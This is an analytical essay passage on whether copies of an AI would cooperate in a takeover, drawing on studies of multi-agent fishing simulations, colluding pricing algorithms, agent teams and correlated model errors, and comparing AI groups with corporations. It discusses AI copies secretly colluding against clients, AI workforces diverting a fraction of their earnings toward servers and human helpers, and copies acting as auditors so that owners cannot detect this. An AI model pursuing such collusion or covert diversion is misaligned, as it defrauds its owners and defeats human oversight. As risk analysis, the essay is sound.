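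Identical training gives copies of an AI some reason to cooperate. Each can predict the others fairly well by considering what it would do itself, and if one has a misaligned goal, the rest probably have it too. But identical systems can still want incompatible things. A million copies of an AI that wanted the world to contain more paperclips would share one goal, but if the AI wanted its own work to get high ratings, each copy would want high ratings for itself, and the copies could end up competing.

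Users will also give AI systems conflicting tasks. Grace imagines brilliant virtual prosecutors facing brilliant virtual defence lawyers, with the courts ending up much as they were before. The lawyers on both sides could be copies of the same model. Researchers can test, at least in present systems, whether these copies would secretly side with each other against their clients.

In one such test in 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues put five AI agents in charge of a simulated lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and discussed the results, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to the original 100 tonnes. The agents could take 10 tonnes each forever. If they took 15 each, the remaining 25 tonnes would grow back to only 50, and the same catch would empty the lake the next month. The researchers tried 15 language models, usually with five copies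 of the same one. Most emptied the lake within the year, and even the best model sustained its resources in fewer than 54% of runs, which is evidence that shared training doesn't automatically produce cooperation. But stronger models did better, as did agents that could talk to one another, so the study gives no reason to expect that AI systems will keep failing to cooperate.

Much simpler programs have learned to cooperate against people without communicating. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pairs of pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. With no instructions to collude and only past prices as input, the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price, and gained about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices rose again over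 several rounds. The gain fell to 64% with three algorithms and 56% with four, so collusion became harder as the group grew. The algorithms also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, while AI systems planning a takeover would have no way to practise on the real world.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect failures like the empty lake. Developers mostly train AI on data and tests that don't react to it, but once people use the system, everyone else adapts. In the paper's imagined example, rival booking systems reserve restaurant tables that they may not need, and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Each system does its job well, but people can't get a table even though many stand empty. The paper argues that more capable systems may make this worse, because the more aggressively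 they exploit a pattern, the sooner others change their behaviour and destroy it. That would hamper a conspiracy of AIs with different goals, but such failures could still harm people, as they do the diners in the example.

### What a crowd is good at

Even a group with a single goal gains much more from its size on some tasks than on others. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an unsigned article from a site devoted largely to AI risk, illustrates this with human groups. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company as large as Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of people from around the world who voted on their moves.

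AI groups show a similar pattern. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 paper by Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. The teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computation. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of a question, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The teams had used part of their computation to communicate. A developer could remove some of this penalty by giving a team more computation, but adding agents wouldn't shorten a chain of dependent steps.

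The programmer Nicholas Carlini ran into the same limit at Anthropic in early 2026, when he had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks for roughly $20,000. At first each copy could fix a different fault. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all got stuck on the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. The copies were good at the work, but Carlini had to find a way to divide it. He used an existing compiler for most of the files, so that each copy met different problems.

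Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of asking many of them for advice. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the judgements of n copies is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A million copies are worth about ten independent advisers if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and two if it is 0.5. Real correlations may well be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, even though they were different models rather than copies. So if one copy misses a flaw in a takeover plan, all the others might miss it too. People who use one copy to check another have the same problem.

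These limits matter less for a plan made up of many separate jobs, such as searching for flaws in a million computer systems. They also don't account for how fast each system thinks, whereas hiring more people doesn't make each person think faster. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person does a year's thinking in under four days, even if each step depends on the one before.

### Have corporations already run the experiment?

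Large companies know and can do more than any individual, and they pursue profit whether or not it is good for people. Grace rewrites the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that nearly all of it still fits. The rewritten argument implies that corporations will probably take control of the future, yet few people believe this, and in practice governments and other organisations keep corporations more or less in check. One could answer that corporations are made of people, or aren't clever or single-minded enough. Grace accepts that these may be good answers, but says the original argument should then mention them.

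The psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed a cruder version of the comparison in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had suggested that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligence reflected its own capitalism. Alexander agrees that companies and AIs both pursue goals without caring about everything people value, even when they know what that is. But he argues that this resemblance is no evidence against AI risk, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants is no evidence that nobody will build a plant. That reply works against Chiang but not against Grace, because she relies on a case where the same premises seem to hold and the conclusion doesn't, rather than on a resemblance.

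Arbital lists the differences she asks for. A company is made of people who would refuse to carry out a plan that killed them, and who can go to prison for what they do on its behalf. An executive who had a rival murdered would bear most of the risk, while the shareholders got most of the benefit. Companies think no faster than their staff, can't redesign their employees' brains, and lose much of what one person knows when it is passed to another. An AI could have perfectly cooperative copies of itself and none of these restraints. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* adds that companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but that he reserved the term for groups far more powerful than any that exist.

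The most important difference between companies and groups of AIs is that companies have human employees, any of whom can refuse, resign or tell the police. AIs' speed and ability to be copied matter too. But rivals of their own size, customers who can leave, and governments with armies also restrain companies, and these restraints would apply to AIs that didn't all cooperate. The replies therefore defend the argument by making it depend on copying, cooperation and the absence of human staff, and no longer on greater intelligence alone.

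The record of companies is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests. By the early nineteenth century, the British East India Company had conquered much of India and ruled it with a private army of about 260,000, most of them Indian soldiers. It needed local people's labour, as Cortés did, and the British government, which was stronger, took over its territory in 1858 after the company's Indian soldiers began a rebellion. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace picked the wrong organisations, since the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. The worst human organisations have been governments, though none has conquered the world.

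### Companies without people

Patel thinks companies run entirely by AI are a greater danger than a conspiracy. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he describes how such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what nearly 200,000 employees are doing. But copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, and a central version could absorb what each copy learned. This would overcome the weakness of plain copying in Henrich's model, where perfect copies add nothing new. Patel says he is guessing, and gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

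A successful company of AIs could also copy itself. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, asks why the best corporations of fifty years ago haven't multiplied and replaced all the others. He answers that they consist of people, who can't be duplicated, so a company's methods fade as its staff change. If companies were software, good methods could spread intact, and competition would improve them much faster.

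Patel doesn't expect one company to take over the whole economy. Businesses grow when it becomes cheaper to organise work internally than to buy it from others, so automated ones would probably be larger than today's. But a company that bought and sold nothing outside itself would have no profits or losses from which to tell when its plans were wrong.

This takeover would happen without fighting, as customers chose cheaper products. Suppose automated companies start with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. They would produce half of all output after about 19 years. A process that takes decades would give voters more time than a sudden attack would to tax the companies, break them up or forbid certain kinds of automation.

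People might also still own the companies. Grace expects AI systems to receive no wages, since they don't need them to work, and to sell what they produce instead of building up private knowledge. Even a huge AI workforce would then have little power of its own. But a workforce that size could get a lot of money by diverting a tiny fraction of what it earns. If a million copies each earned their owners $100,000 a year, they would bring in $100 billion, and diverting a thousandth of that would give them $100 million a year to spend on servers and human helpers. Grace mentions a subtler way to take a share, in which AI systems write effective advertisements that also slightly serve their own ends.

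Owners would find this hard to detect. Shareholders already know less than managers about what a company is doing, and Patel expects the gap to become much wider when managers know everything that happens in the firm and shareholders know no more than they do now. A shareholder who suspects a human executive can ask other staff, hire auditors or go to court. In an automated economy, the staff would be copies of the executive, and the auditors might be too. Owners would still have a legal claim to the profits, but human workers would be losing their leverage at the same time. The value of the owners' claim would therefore depend on whether the AI systems running the companies, and perhaps the courts, continued to honour it.
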